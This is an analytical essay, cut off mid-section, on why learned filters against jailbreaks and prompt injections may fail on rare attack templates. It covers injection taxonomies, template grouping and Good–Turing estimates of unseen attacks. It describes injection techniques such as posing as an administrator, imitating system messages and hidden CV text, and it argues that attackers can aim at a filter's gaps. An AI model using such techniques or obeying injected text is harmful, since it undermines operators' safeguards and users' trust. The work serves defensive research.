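# Heavy-tailed distributions of attack prompts and the limits of learned filters

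## Attack prompts, learned filters and the argument to be tested

An attack prompt is text written to make a large language model break the rules of its developer, its operator or its user. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Companies that run these models often put filters around them to catch attacks. Many are learned filters, also called guardrails. A developer trains a classifier on examples of attacks and harmless messages, and the classifier then sorts new text into these two classes.

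Attackers appear to rely on a small set of known prompts, while many others turn up only once or a few times each. Such a distribution of attempts per prompt has a heavy tail, meaning that rare or extreme cases have far more weight than they would under an exponential decline. A filter that learns from past attacks gets many examples of the popular prompts and few of each of the others. A natural suspicion is that the filter will be weak where it has few examples, and that a good test score may hide this weakness. This suspicion combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

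### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack prompt by which a user tries to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. For example, a user whose request was refused might ask again in the form of a play in which the chatbot is a character without rules. Role-play is a technique, meaning a way of constructing an attack. A template is a particular wording of a technique that people copy, changing only the request inside it. One technique can have many templates.

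NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts hand-written jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some create a conflict between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its safety training. Others put the request into a form the model can process but its safety training did not cover.

A prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, a company might build a translation tool by placing the instruction "translate this into French" before whatever a visitor enters. An injection succeeds if a visitor asks the tool to skip the translation and write a limerick, and it does.

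In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. David C attributes the problem to the model receiving the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text, with nothing inside the model to enforce a boundary between them, whereas a database can keep commands and data apart.

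Injections of this kind already exist on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70 percent were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. The most common template would disrupt an AI reader's work rather than steal anything, by telling it to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

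Usage of these terms varies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a January 2024 blog post, Willison objected that an earlier edition of the NIST report wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition uses a broader term, "direct prompting attack", for any attack by the primary user on the model, and defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack on the restrictions placed on the model's output. Jailbreaking and prompt injection can still overlap, since a user may override an application's instructions to get forbidden content.

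### How a learned filter works

*SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), classifies filters by where they act. A filter can check the prompt before the model processes it, check the answer before the user receives it, or use the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Using activations takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces them anyway, but it requires access to the inside of the model.

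These positions can also be combined. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to run one classifier on prompts and another on answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that assesses the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look innocent on its own. When human testers attacked both systems, the new one had less than half as many serious breaches per attempt as the old one, though the two systems guarded different Claude models.

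The simplest filters block text that matches hand-written patterns, such as a known phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase without limit. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the hand-written patterns from his own open-source tool on 8,276 attack prompts from three public benchmarks. They caught about 92 percent of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of the subtler indirect injections that lacked the telltale words. Learned filters are attractive because they may pick up what rephrased attacks have in common.

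*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains a filter on activations. The developers start with prompts labelled 1 if they seek help with a cyberattack and 0 if they do not. They pass each prompt through the language model, record the activations, and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. Training adjusts the probe to bring its scores as close to the labels as possible, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. For a new prompt *x*, the probe returns a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1. A filter that reads text learns in much the same way, but from words instead of activations.

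The labelled examples can come from existing datasets or be synthetic. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic exchanges generated from a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A learned filter therefore need not depend only on attacks that someone has already tried, which complicates any argument that starts from the frequencies of past attacks.

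To turn a score into a decision, the developer picks a threshold τ, and the filter flags the prompt if *s*(*x*) > τ. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on a separate set of examples by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, with more weight on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their whole-exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Both teams also built two-stage systems, in which a classifier that uses little compute handles the easy cases and passes suspicious or uncertain ones to a classifier that uses more.

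### Three error rates

The following counts are invented. They describe a system in which one filter checks prompts and the model behind it may still refuse any that the filter lets through.

| | Total | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 30 |
| Harmless prompts | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 | n/a |

The miss rate is the fraction of attacks that the filter lets through, here 100 / 1,000, or 10 percent. Statisticians call it the false negative rate; Wang and colleagues and *SelfGrader* (2026) call it the "pass guardrail rate". The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the fraction of harmless prompts that the filter blocks, here 50 / 10,000, or 0.5 percent. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim against the whole system, here 30 / 1,000, or 3 percent. With a single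 filter on prompts, the attack success rate equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of missed attacks that succeed (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03).

A low attack success rate may be due more to the model than to the filter, and a filter can block some attacks without much effect on that rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks succeeded 74 percent of the time against an undefended model. A separate guard model cut that to 3 percent, but five of six other safeguards left the rate within the margin of error of the undefended figure. An attack that gets through may also make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one disguising attack and to 32.3 percent under another. For systems that check answers as well as prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports separately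 how many jailbreaks get past the input check and how many of those the output check catches.

Even the small false alarm rate in the table can lead a filter to block more harmless prompts than attacks, because harmless prompts usually far outnumber attacks. If the same filter receives a million harmless prompts alongside its 1,000 attacks, it will block 5,000 harmless prompts and 900 attacks. Operators therefore push for very low false alarm rates and accept some misses in return. On the harmless test prompts in *GuardrailAgent*, false alarm rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2 percent for OpenAI's moderation filter. A miss rate means very little without the false alarm rate, because a filter could avoid all misses by blocking every prompt.

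### The argument in five premises

The same worry arose much earlier with spam and malware filters. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), researchers showed in 2004 that a few careful changes could get an email past a learned spam filter and leave it readable. Around the same time, Fawcett objected in *"In vivo" spam filtering* to treating spam as a fixed classification problem when spammers kept adapting. *Trident* (2026) reports that malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise them until no tool flags them.

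For language models, the argument runs as follows.

1. Attempts concentrate on a few templates, while many other templates appear rarely.
2. A filter that learns from observed attempts misses the rare attacks more often than the common ones.
3. The rare attacks are not merely old techniques in new combinations, which the filter would catch anyway.
4. Attackers can choose to send what the filter misses.
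5. Benchmarks draw their attacks from those that people have already observed.

Therefore a high benchmark score does not show that a filter protects the system behind it.

Here, "benchmark" means a static benchmark, which is a fixed set of attack prompts that evaluators collect beforehand and use to score defences. The conclusion is only that a high score does not establish that a filter protects the system very well, though the filter might still do so.

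Let *p*ᵢ be the share of incoming attacks that use template *i*, and *m*ᵢ the filter's miss rate on that template. The miss rate in actual use is the sum of *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ over all templates. A benchmark with template shares *b*ᵢ measures the sum of *b*ᵢ*m*ᵢ instead. The two sums are guaranteed to match if the filter has the same miss rate on every template, or if the benchmark has the same mix of templates as the real attacks; otherwise they match only by chance. According to the argument, *m*ᵢ is high where *p*ᵢ is low, *b*ᵢ is zero for templates that nobody has recorded, and attackers can shift *p*ᵢ towards whatever the filter handles worst.

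Suppose that common templates make up 95 percent of attempts and the filter misses 1 percent of them, while rare templates make up the other 5 percent and the filter misses 60 percent of those. A benchmark containing only common templates would show a miss rate of 1 percent. The miss rate in actual use would be about 4 percent, which is worse but not disastrous. If attackers switched entirely to rare templates, it would rise to 60 percent. The argument therefore depends largely on the premise that attackers can choose which templates to use. That premise might support the conclusion even without a heavy tail, since an attacker who can find a gap can exploit it no matter how often others have used it. But if few attackers look for gaps, the size of the tail and the filter's miss rate on it matter a good deal.

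The claim that attempts concentrate on a few templates is empirical. In the web data of Khodayari and colleagues, 54 of 363 templates account for 95 percent of the injections. This figure depends on what counts as the same template, and instructions planted on web pages may follow a different pattern from jailbreaks typed into a chatbot.

Whether filters do worse on rare attacks is also an empirical question, but a test can easily measure the effect of unfamiliarity instead of rarity. When Fomin withheld an entire dataset from a classifier's training and then tested the classifier on it, a standard measure of how well it separates attacks from harmless prompts fell from 0.996 to 0.912 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The classifier did worse on unfamiliar prompts, but an unfamiliar attack is not necessarily a rare one. The security company Sangfor reports in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*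 (2026) that novel jailbreak techniques and harmful topics missing from the training data most often breach its deployed filter. Requests on those missing topics can use quite ordinary wording, so a count of rare templates would not include them.

The premise about recombination is also empirical, but testing it requires first deciding what makes a technique new. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) contains evidence for both sides. Classifiers caught almost every jailbreak of a type missing from their training data when the data included closely related types, but they did worse the more distinct the missing type was. If most rare attacks are closely related to common ones, the gap in what filters catch could be small.

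The claim that attackers can choose prompts that the filter misses is partly conceptual, because someone who knows of a gap and can send any text can aim for that gap. How often attackers find gaps by probing the filter, and how much time and skill this takes, are empirical questions.

The premise about benchmarks is also partly conceptual, because a fixed test set has to exist before anyone can compute a score on it. Whether its makers invent new attacks for it is an empirical question. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) state in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for the industry consortium MLCommons, that they do not invent new attacks. They take representative attacks from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions, and keep the exact selection secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to it.

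## What counts as one attack

The first premise of the argument is that attempts concentrate on a few templates while many others appear rarely. To measure how often an attack occurs, a researcher has to decide which prompts count as the same attack, using a rule that assigns every collected prompt to a group. The frequency of a group is the number of prompts in it, and the distribution of attacks is the list of these frequencies. The distribution therefore depends on the rule as well as the prompts.

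The researcher also has to choose whether to count conversations or prompts. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 master's students attack an Italian language model, often over several turns. The 1,364 conversations they collected average 2.95 adversarial prompts each, so the dataset contains either 1,364 attacks or about 4,000.

### Four levels

Two prompts can count as the same attack at four levels. The narrowest is exact wording, where the prompts must match character for character. The next two are the template and the technique, as already defined. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) calls the replaceable request in a template the payload, and notes that some jailbreaks have none because they ask the model to comply with any request. The broadest level is the mechanism, a feature of the model's behaviour that several techniques can exploit, such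 as its tendency to follow text that looks like part of its own instructions.

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, includes an example that illustrates the difference. An email assistant is summarising a user's inbox. One message claims to come from the system administrator and tells the assistant to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address.

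Suppose the attacker now asks for the contact list instead of the notes. The wording changes within the same template, and most people would call this the same attack. A filter might still treat the two versions differently, because the requests that most often get past Sangfor's deployed filter include those on topics missing from its training data.

Next, the attacker rewrites every sentence but still poses as the administrator. If the rewriting goes far enough, the template is new, but the technique is unchanged. If the attacker then drops the administrator and claims an emergency, the technique changes. Both versions give the assistant a reason to comply, so Damianakis and Psounis would assign them to the same mechanism. Finally, the attacker gives no reason and formats the message to look like output from the assistant's own system. This relies on where the text appears to come from,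 so it is new at every level.

| Change to the attack | Exact wording | Template | Technique | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different request | new | same | same | same |
| Every sentence rewritten | new | new | same | same |
| Emergency instead of administrator | new | new | new | same |
| Imitation of a system message instead of a reason | new | new | new | new |

Other researchers would fill in the table differently. Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism. They class claims to an administrative role as privilege escalation and appeals to urgency as persuasion, so in their scheme switching to an emergency already changes the mechanism. They also class writing in capitals as simulating authority, while Damianakis and Psounis class it as emphasis, a technique for manipulating the instruction itself.

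### How researchers group prompts

Grouping by exact wording needs only a search for duplicates. To group prompts into templates, researchers usually measure how similar each pair of texts is and choose a cut-off above which two texts count as the same. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) uses four such measures to check how closely a rewritten jailbreak template follows its original. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. The second also compares words but gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. The third counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The fourth compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

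A fixed cut-off on Jaccard similarity is stricter for short prompts than for long ones. Suppose an attacker reuses a prompt with four content words and replaces "notes" with "contacts". The two versions share three of their five distinct words, a similarity of 0.6, so with a cut-off of 0.75 they would count as separate templates, although only the request has changed. Two prompts of twenty words that differ in one would score 19/21, or about 0.90, and count as the same template.

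Removing the variable parts before grouping reduces this problem. Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and random-looking strings in injections from the web with placeholders, then grouped the injections by word overlap, with a cut-off of 0.75, into the 363 templates mentioned above. *JailbreaksOverTime* instead uses a language model to separate each template from its payload.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, compared 1,405 jailbreak prompts by edit distance. They linked every pair with a similarity above 0.5, which kept 0.457 percent of all possible links. An algorithm that looks for densely linked communities then found 131 of them. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm mattered little. But all four used the same links, so their agreement does not show that 0.5 was a good cut-off.

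A looser cut-off usually shortens the tail. For example, a strict cut-off might sort ten prompts into groups of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A looser one might add one of the single prompts to the largest group and pair two others, giving groups of 5, 2, 2 and 1. There are now four groups instead of six, and one single prompt instead of four. If loosening the cut-off only merges groups, the number of single prompts can never rise, because a prompt that resembles no other under the looser cut-off resembled no other under the stricter one. Community-finding algorithms can also move prompts between groups, so with them the number tends to fall but can rise.

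Meanwhile, the largest group in the example has grown from 40 to 50 percent of the prompts. Loosening the cut-off makes attempts look more concentrated on a few templates, but it also makes rare templates look less numerous. A researcher therefore could not strengthen both halves of the premise just by moving the cut-off in one direction.

Word overlap misses paraphrases, so Khodayari and colleagues switched to sentence embeddings to identify what the injections were for. Their clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar embeddings and does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. Two researchers then read each cluster and labelled its objective.

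Researchers generally rely on labels to identify techniques. Khodayari and colleagues described each of eight techniques in a sentence, had a language model estimate whether a prompt implied that sentence, and reviewed the labels by hand. They found an attempt to override the model's task in 99 percent of injections and concluded that the injections differ more in intent than in form. The search method probably raised that figure, because it looked for known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and would have missed injections that used none of them.

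The number of techniques depends heavily on whether the labeller may add new ones, which can form a long tail. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers read about 200 adversarial prompts that users had sent to chatbots and identified 35 jailbreak tactics. They then had GPT-4 look for these and any new tactics in 16,854 prompts, and it returned 105,438 mentions. They clustered these by the similarity of their definitions, because tactics with very different names often turned out to be the same, and were left with 5,688 supposedly unique tactics. Damianakis and Psounis gave their model a fixed list of 34 techniques for prompt injections, which it could not add to. The two projects studied different attacks, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

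### The PIAtlas corpus and taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis pooled twenty public datasets of prompt injections, with 868,374 records in all. Removing exact duplicates left 444,498 distinct instructions. Instructions that differed only by an extra space counted as distinct. Some of the 444,498 are competition entries that are not attacks.

Where the text allowed it, Damianakis and Psounis also separated the reusable template from its payload, which gave 63,529 distinct templates. Of these, 58,866 come from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted to its defences. The other 4,663, which they call the curated templates, come from thirteen benchmarks. They labelled all of the curated templates and a random 4,000 from the competition, 8,663 in total.

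To build the taxonomy, they held the attacker's request fixed and identified six other parts of the text that an attacker could change to make the model comply. Each part defines a class of techniques that share a mechanism. The classes contain 34 techniques, which divide into 131 sub-techniques, or recognisable forms of a technique. For example, claiming authority is a technique, and posing as an administrator and citing an official policy are two of its sub-techniques. The labels specify the technique but not the sub-technique.

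| Class | What the attacker changes | Example with the email assistant | Techniques | Share of curated templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancels earlier instructions | 7 | 99.2% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitates a system message | 5 | 35.3% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is | Puts the request in code | 8 | 5.4% |
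| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims to be the administrator | 7 | 29.5% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Gives the assistant a role without rules | 4 | 13.6% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Dictates how the reply must begin | 3 | 8.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a template can belong to several classes. The median curated template combines two classes and three techniques. About 77 percent draw on one or two classes, 38 percent on only one, and none on more than five. The competition templates have a rather different mix. Dataset makers chose which templates to include, so these figures are not estimates of how often attackers use each class.

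The curated templates contain 33 of the 34 techniques, in 631 distinct combinations, with an average of about seven templates per combination. When the techniques are grouped into classes, the templates contain only 41 of the 63 possible combinations. Counting each combination of techniques as a separate attack therefore yields far more rare attacks than counting each technique separately.

Some of the 631 combinations are probably labelling errors. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. The first author then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. But the model and the author assigned identical sets of techniques to only 56 percent of the templates, and a single added or missing technique makes a new combination, so the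 class figures are more reliable than the count of combinations. The human labels also came from only one person, who had helped write the taxonomy.

Even the count of templates depends on small choices about how to group them. Agent Security Bench, one of the thirteen benchmarks, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. If templates that differ only in tool name were counted as one, those 2,000 would become five, and the curated total would fall to about 2,670.

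### Whether embeddings recover techniques

Labelling by technique is slow and depends on somebody's taxonomy. If prompts built in the same way had similar embeddings, a researcher could find the groups automatically. Damianakis and Psounis tested this on the curated templates, with each payload replaced by a placeholder. They computed embeddings with two models, running one both with and without an instruction to represent the text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic. They sorted each set of embeddings into 33 clusters and compared the clusters with the 631 combinations of labels.

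Their main measure was adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (*H* − E[*I*])

Here *I* is the amount of information a template's cluster gives about its label, E[*I*] is the amount expected from random clusters of the same sizes, and *H* is the average entropy of the two groupings, a measure of how finely they divide the templates. A score of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 means the clusters and labels match perfectly. One model scored 0.51 with the instruction and 0.36 without it, and the other model scored 0.26. Grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from scored 0.40, so only the instructed model beat a method that ignores the text.

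The clusters rarely group templates that use the same techniques if they come from different benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis tested this by comparing pairs of templates on a two-dimensional map of the instructed model's embeddings, divided into ten clusters. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same set of techniques fell in the same cluster 98 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for templates with different sets. Across benchmarks, templates with the same set did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

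Random pairs of templates shared a cluster 15 percent of the time, but that rate is inflated because many of the pairs come from a single benchmark. Pairs from different benchmarks that use different techniques are a fairer comparison, and they shared a cluster 1.3 percent of the time. Using the same technique therefore did not appear to make templates from different benchmarks more likely to share a cluster. For example, plain commands with added emphasis dominate one cluster of 800 templates from Agent Security Bench and a separate cluster of 738 from two other sources.

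A researcher who used these clusters to count attacks would count the same construction once for each benchmark's writing style, and would sometimes merge different constructions from the same benchmark. Adding datasets would then lengthen the tail even if they contained no new techniques. The labels are noisy and the test requires identical sets of techniques, so the 0.3 percent figure may overstate the failure. Still, the result is a good reason to check embedding clusters before treating them as techniques.

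### Which level matters to a filter

Nearly every attack is new when judged by its exact wording. About half of the records that Damianakis and Psounis collected were exact duplicates, but about 95 percent of those duplicates came from two sources. Only about 5 percent of the records in the other sources were duplicates, although the publishers may have already removed some.

Almost no attacks use a new mechanism. Damianakis and Psounis checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications of attacks, and none required a class beyond their six. But their rules make this outcome likely. Every injection gives an instruction, so a text that fits no other class counts as instruction manipulation. They allow a new class only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that it recurs in at least three independent sources. An attack could therefore be unfamiliar to a filter long before it counted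 as a new mechanism.

So "attackers constantly invent new attacks" and "attackers keep reusing the same few tricks" can both be true of the same data, depending on how attacks are grouped. For the argument about filters, it is most useful to group attacks so that a filter's miss rate is roughly the same throughout each group. If a filter catches one template of a technique and misses another, the technique's average miss rate is wrong for both templates, and attackers can switch to the one it misses, as in the earlier example of common and rare templates.

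The main case for counting templates is that a filter receives text, and the embedding test suggests that differences in wording can outweigh a shared construction, at least for general-purpose encoders. A filter trained to recognise attacks might learn to ignore some of those differences. Templates are also what people copy from one another, so they are the natural unit for a claim about reuse. Finally, two researchers who use the same similarity measure and cut-off will get the same groups, but they might not if each wrote their own list of techniques.

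On the other hand, templates can be too narrow. If a template appears only once in a test, its measured miss rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Pooling templates that share a technique gives a more stable estimate. Attackers can also produce endless new templates by paraphrasing, and these may be no harder for the filter to catch. The classifiers caught almost every jailbreak of an unseen type when their training data included closely related types, so they were evidently not memorising templates.

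Giarrusso and colleagues add a reason that applies to conversations. An attacker can spread a request over several innocent-looking turns. A label for the harmful content describes little of the turns that lead up to it, but a label for the technique can apply to them too.

Grouping attacks by mechanism is too broad for estimating miss rates, since nearly all injections share one mechanism, but it is useful for choosing a defence. For example, decoding text before filtering may help against obfuscation but does nothing about a false claim of authority in plain English.

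I would count reuse by template and then check which techniques the rare templates use.

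## Heavy tails and the share of attacks not yet seen

The number of attempts per template shows how strongly attackers concentrate on a few templates. These counts also give information about templates missing from the collection. The unseen share is the probability that the next attack uses one of these missing templates.

### What makes a tail heavy

A quantity *X* has a heavy tail if P(*X* > *x*) declines more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every λ > 0, e^(λ*x*) P(*X* > *x*) grows without limit as *x* increases.

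Suppose that one template in ten receives at least 10 attempts. Under an exponential decline, the proportion might shrink tenfold with every further 10 attempts, so only one template in ten billion would receive at least 100. If instead the proportion with at least *x* attempts is 1/*x*, one template in a hundred receives at least 100.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the average can be a very poor guide to the typical case or the extremes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the example of American cities, towns and villages. Their average population in the 2000 census was 8,226, while New York had about 8 million people.

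The 1/*x* rule is an example of a power law, in which doubling *x* always divides the probability by the same number. For templates, it is convenient to write the law in terms of rank. Order the templates from most to least common, and let the probability that an attempt uses the *r*-th be

*p*ᵣ = *C* *r*^(−*a*), with *a* > 1.

The constant *C* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the list of templates is infinite, *a* must be greater than 1, because otherwise the sum of *r*^(−*a*) is infinite. If *a* = 1.5, the second template receives about 35 percent as many attempts as the first, and the tenth about 3 percent as many.

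### Giant templates, rare templates and harm

"Heavy tail" can refer to three different properties of attacks. A few templates may have enormous counts, rare templates may together make up much of the probability, or rare attacks may cause most of the harm. The rank law covers only the first two, which concern frequency, and under it one increases as the other decreases. The figures below follow from the formula.

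| | *a* = 1.25 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts using the most common template | 22% | 38% | 61% |
| Share using the ten most common | 52% | 76% | 94% |
| Share using templates outside the top 100 | 27% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Distinct templates expected in 1,000 attempts | 340 | 141 | 43 |
| Expected unseen share after 1,000 attempts | 27% | 9% | 2% |

A larger *a* makes the most common templates more common and the unseen share smaller. Two analysts who call a collection "heavier-tailed" may therefore be describing opposite changes in *a*, if one means that its top template is huge and the other means that rare templates make up a large part of it.

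Published exponents can add to the confusion because many describe the distribution of counts instead of ranks. Under the rank law, the number of templates with probability at least *x* is proportional to *x*^(−1/*a*). When *a* is larger, this number falls more slowly as *x* increases, so the tail of the counts is heavier while the tail of the ranked list is lighter. In Clauset and colleagues' notation, the exponent for counts is 1 + 1/*a*. They estimate it at 1.95 for the words of *Moby Dick*, which corresponds to an *a* of about 1.05.

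The trade-off between a dominant template and a large unseen share comes from describing the whole distribution with a single number. In real attacks, one template could account for half of all attempts while thousands of rare ones share the other half, making both the top template's share and the unseen share large.

Let *h*ᵢ be the average harm when the filter misses an attack that uses template *i*. The expected harm per attempt is the sum of *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ*h*ᵢ over all templates, where *m*ᵢ is the miss rate as before. If one attempt in 10,000 uses a template that does 100,000 times as much harm as the others, and the filter misses all templates equally often, that template causes about 90 percent of the expected harm.

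Finding this out requires data on harm, because counts of attempts contain no information about *h*ᵢ. Clauset and colleagues examined one such dataset, a record of 9,101 terrorist attacks. The average attack killed about 4 people and the worst killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths. These data show that severity varies enormously between attacks, but not whether the deadliest attacks used unusual methods.

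### Estimating the unseen share

Suppose a collection contains *n* independent attempts, each of which uses template *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. An attempt does not use template *i* with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, so none of the *n* attempts uses it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The unseen share is the total probability of the templates missing from the collection, so its expected value is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all templates. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) starts from this formula.

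The formula can't be used directly because nobody knows the probabilities. Alan Turing found a way around this while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It uses the number of templates that appear exactly once.

Template *i* appears exactly once with probability *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* attempts could be the one that uses it. Adding this up over all templates gives the expected number that appear once. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the expected unseen share after *n* − 1 attempts. One attempt more or less hardly matters in a large collection, so

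unseen share ≈ templates that appear once ÷ attempts.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, also explain it by removing each attempt from the collection in turn and checking whether its template appears among the rest. Each removed attempt stands in for the next attack. It looks new only if its template appeared exactly once in the full collection, so the fraction of removed attempts that look new is the Good–Turing estimate.

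In an invented collection of 1,000 attempts, 50 templates appear once and 20 appear twice. The estimate is 50 / 1,000, or 5 percent, so about one in twenty further attempts should use a template that is not in the collection.

Two kinds of error affect this figure. First, the estimate is slightly too high on average because it really applies to 999 attempts. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives an upper bound of 2/(*n* + 1) on this bias, or 0.2 percentage points here.

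Chance matters more. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the mean squared error that, apart from a very small remainder, needs only the expected numbers of templates that appear once and twice, *N*₁ and *N*₂:

(2*N*₂/*n* + (*N*₁/*n*)(1 − *N*₁/*n*)) / *n*.

Substituting the observed numbers for the expected ones gives (0.04 + 0.0475) / 1,000, and the square root of this is about 0.9 percentage points. Allowing twice that on either side of the estimate gives a range of roughly 3 to 7 percent.

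The estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the total number of templates. But its guarantee covers absolute error, and a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny unseen share. If no template appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, although rare templates might still exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that the relative error need not vanish as the sample grows, unless the distribution meets some further condition. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), a tail that resembles a power law is enough to make it vanish.

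The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share depends on the rule for grouping prompts. In the earlier example of ten prompts, the estimate would be 40 percent under the strict cut-off, which left four single prompts, and 10 percent under the looser one, which left only one. An estimate of the unseen share therefore means little unless the reader knows which grouping rule was used.

If the assumptions hold, the unseen share also limits how much new templates can raise a filter's miss rate. In the invented collection, attacks with unseen templates make up about 5 percent of all attempts, so missing every one of them would add at most about 5 percentage points to the miss rate.

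### How quickly more data helps

The rank law also predicts how the unseen share changes as a collection grows. After *n* attempts, most templates with a probability well above 1/*n* have appeared, and most with a probability well below it have not. The boundary is near the rank *r* where *C* *r*^(−*a*) = 1/*n*, which gives *r* = (*Cn*)^(1/*a*). The number of distinct templates seen therefore grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*).

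The unseen share is roughly the total probability beyond that rank. The sum of *r*^(−*a*) beyond rank *R* is proportional to *R*^(1−*a*). Substituting *n*^(1/*a*) for *R* shows that the unseen share falls in proportion to *n*^(1/*a* − 1). *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives rigorous versions of both laws for independent draws from fixed frequencies.

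Halving the unseen share takes 2^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times as many attempts, which is 8 times as many at *a* = 1.5 and 32 times as many at *a* = 1.25. In the table above, the unseen share at *a* = 1.5 was about 9 percent after 1,000 attempts, so getting it below 5 percent would take about 8,000. At *a* = 1.25 it was 27 percent after 1,000 attempts, and getting it to 14 percent would take 32,000. Cutting the unseen share to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many attempts at *a* = 1.5 and 100,000 times as many at *a* = 1.25.

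By contrast, Gnedin and colleagues show that the proportion of distinct templates that appear only once approaches 1/*a*, which is two thirds at *a* = 1.5 and four fifths at *a* = 1.25. Kalai and Vempala (2024) likewise note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that in power-law data a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows.

This proportion is easy to confuse with the unseen share because both are calculated from the number of templates that appear once. At *a* = 1.5, a collection of 1,000 attempts should contain about 141 templates, of which about 94 appear once. That is two thirds of the templates, but the unseen share is only 94 / 1,000, or about 9 percent. After a million attempts, most templates would still have appeared only once, but the unseen share would be below 1 percent.

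### Testing for a power law

Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, these forecasts depend on a power law. The usual way to look for one is to plot frequency against size with both axes logarithmic. If *p*(*x*) is proportional to *x*^(−α), then ln *p*(*x*) equals a constant minus α ln *x*, and the plot is a straight line with slope −α.

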